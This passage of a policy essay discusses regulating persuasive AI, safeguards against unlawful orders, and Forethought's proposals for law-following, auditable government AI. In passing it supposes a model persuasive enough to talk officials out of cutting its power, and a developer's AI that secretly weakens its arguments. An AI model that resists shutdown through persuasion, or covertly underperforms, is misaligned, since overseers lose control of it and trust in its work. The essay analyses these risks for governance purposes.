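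One objection is that the ban's scope is unclear. If "superhuman" means beating human experts in short typed conversations, the ban would cover models that people already use for homework and email, but if the ability has to hold across many settings, no model is known to qualify. Persuasion is also hard to test before release, as OpenAI's defender mentioned, and that would be a problem for the FTC too.

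An AI's ability to persuade is hard to separate from its useful abilities, since much of its persuasiveness seems to come from the number of facts it can supply. A law against persuasive models could therefore discourage informative ones, and American courts might see it as a restriction on speech. The law also wouldn't prevent influence through favors or dependence.

Finally, officials would have to enforce the ban against the developer. If a model is persuasive enough to stop them from cutting off its power, it may be persuasive enough to stop them from applying the ban. The ban would therefore have to take effect while models were still much less persuasive than that, when the case for it would look weakest.

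### Lawful orders and unlawful ones

Safeguards that make officials more reliable can also make them more likely to carry out unlawful orders. If South Korea's enforcers had been perfectly reliable in December 2024, they would have closed the National Assembly. Automatic triggers and rapid replacement of people who refuse add more to this danger than other safeguards do, because they make officials' judgment matter less and so help whoever gives the orders. Records of their contacts, separate advisers and better information add less, because they help officials decide for themselves, which can include recognizing an unlawful order.

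Forethought is mainly worried about governments. It expects them to use the most capable AI in the armed forces, intelligence, surveillance and policing, where outside oversight is already weak. AI would also replace the soldiers and officials who now refuse or stall unlawful orders. Forethought rates this risk as about as important as the risk from AI that pursues harmful goals of its own.

Its proposals would make government AI obey the law rather than one leader. Developers would train it to follow the law and not just instructions, or at least to refuse to help overthrow the constitution. Several people might have to authorize an autonomous weapon, and the law could cap how much autonomous force any one person commands. Software would report suspicious behavior by government AI to a court or congressional committee, and Congress's auditors would get more capacity to examine AI in national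 security. The article argues that AI can be easier to audit than people because it reasons in writing and creates records automatically. It also describes the annual defense and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass, as a practical opportunity for these changes.

Using a law-following AI system would partly protect both lawful enforcement and refusal. The system would carry out a valid order against the company that built it, and it would have no career or family to exploit. But it would need to determine what the law was. A system ordered in February 2026 to enforce Anthropic's exclusion from defense work would have had to predict how two courts would rule, and they reached opposite results. Its designers could have it refer doubtful orders to a judge, but a developer could then delay a measure just by raising doubts.

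The developer might also have built the system, so someone else would have to supply the auditing software. Forethought accepts that some of its rules could slow the adoption of AI. It takes that drawback seriously, because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition, and it prefers safeguards that give up little capability.

The conflict is easier to manage if the rules depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A company can resume a training run after a three-day pause, but an unlawful arrest or shooting is harder to undo. A state could therefore let one official order a short pause that lapses unless a court confirms it, but allow officers to refuse orders to use force against people. An officer who refused would have to give written reasons and send the order straight to a judge. A conscientious officer could do this easily, but a bribed one would have to invent a legal argument.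 A government could still order one pause after another against a company it disliked, and a judge has already found that the US government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The law would therefore need to limit repeated pauses.

### Persuasive AI on the state's side

A state could also use persuasive AI. An agency with two lawyers and a week to answer a 4,000-page brief could have an AI check the citations and draft a reply. The agency might not need the best model, since extra computing power seems to add little persuasiveness. Human judges in the debate experiment chose the right answer more often after hearing two AI systems argue.

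But equal persuasive power doesn't guarantee a correct decision. False claims seem to persuade people about as well as true ones, so an official who hears two persuasive arguments may have no better idea of who is right. The state's AI would help most in settings like a court, where each side can check the other's evidence and a judge has to give reasons.

Using such an AI on the state's own officers would be much more dangerous. A government might want it to reassure marshals and prosecutors whom a developer was trying to discourage, but it could also reassure officers who had good reason to refuse. A persuasive AI could have immediately given the officer who delayed the helicopters in Seoul a plausible explanation. Officers also find it harder to ignore their superiors than a company's lawyers, and a government can punish them for disagreeing.

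An existing executive order requires AI in the US government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and Forethought would like Congress to refine those requirements and write them into law. An AI that checks a developer's claims would be compatible with the requirements, but one that the government instructs to win over its officers would be hard to reconcile with them. The state would probably have to buy either system from a developer, and a developer with a stake in the case could refuse to supply it or secretly weaken its arguments.
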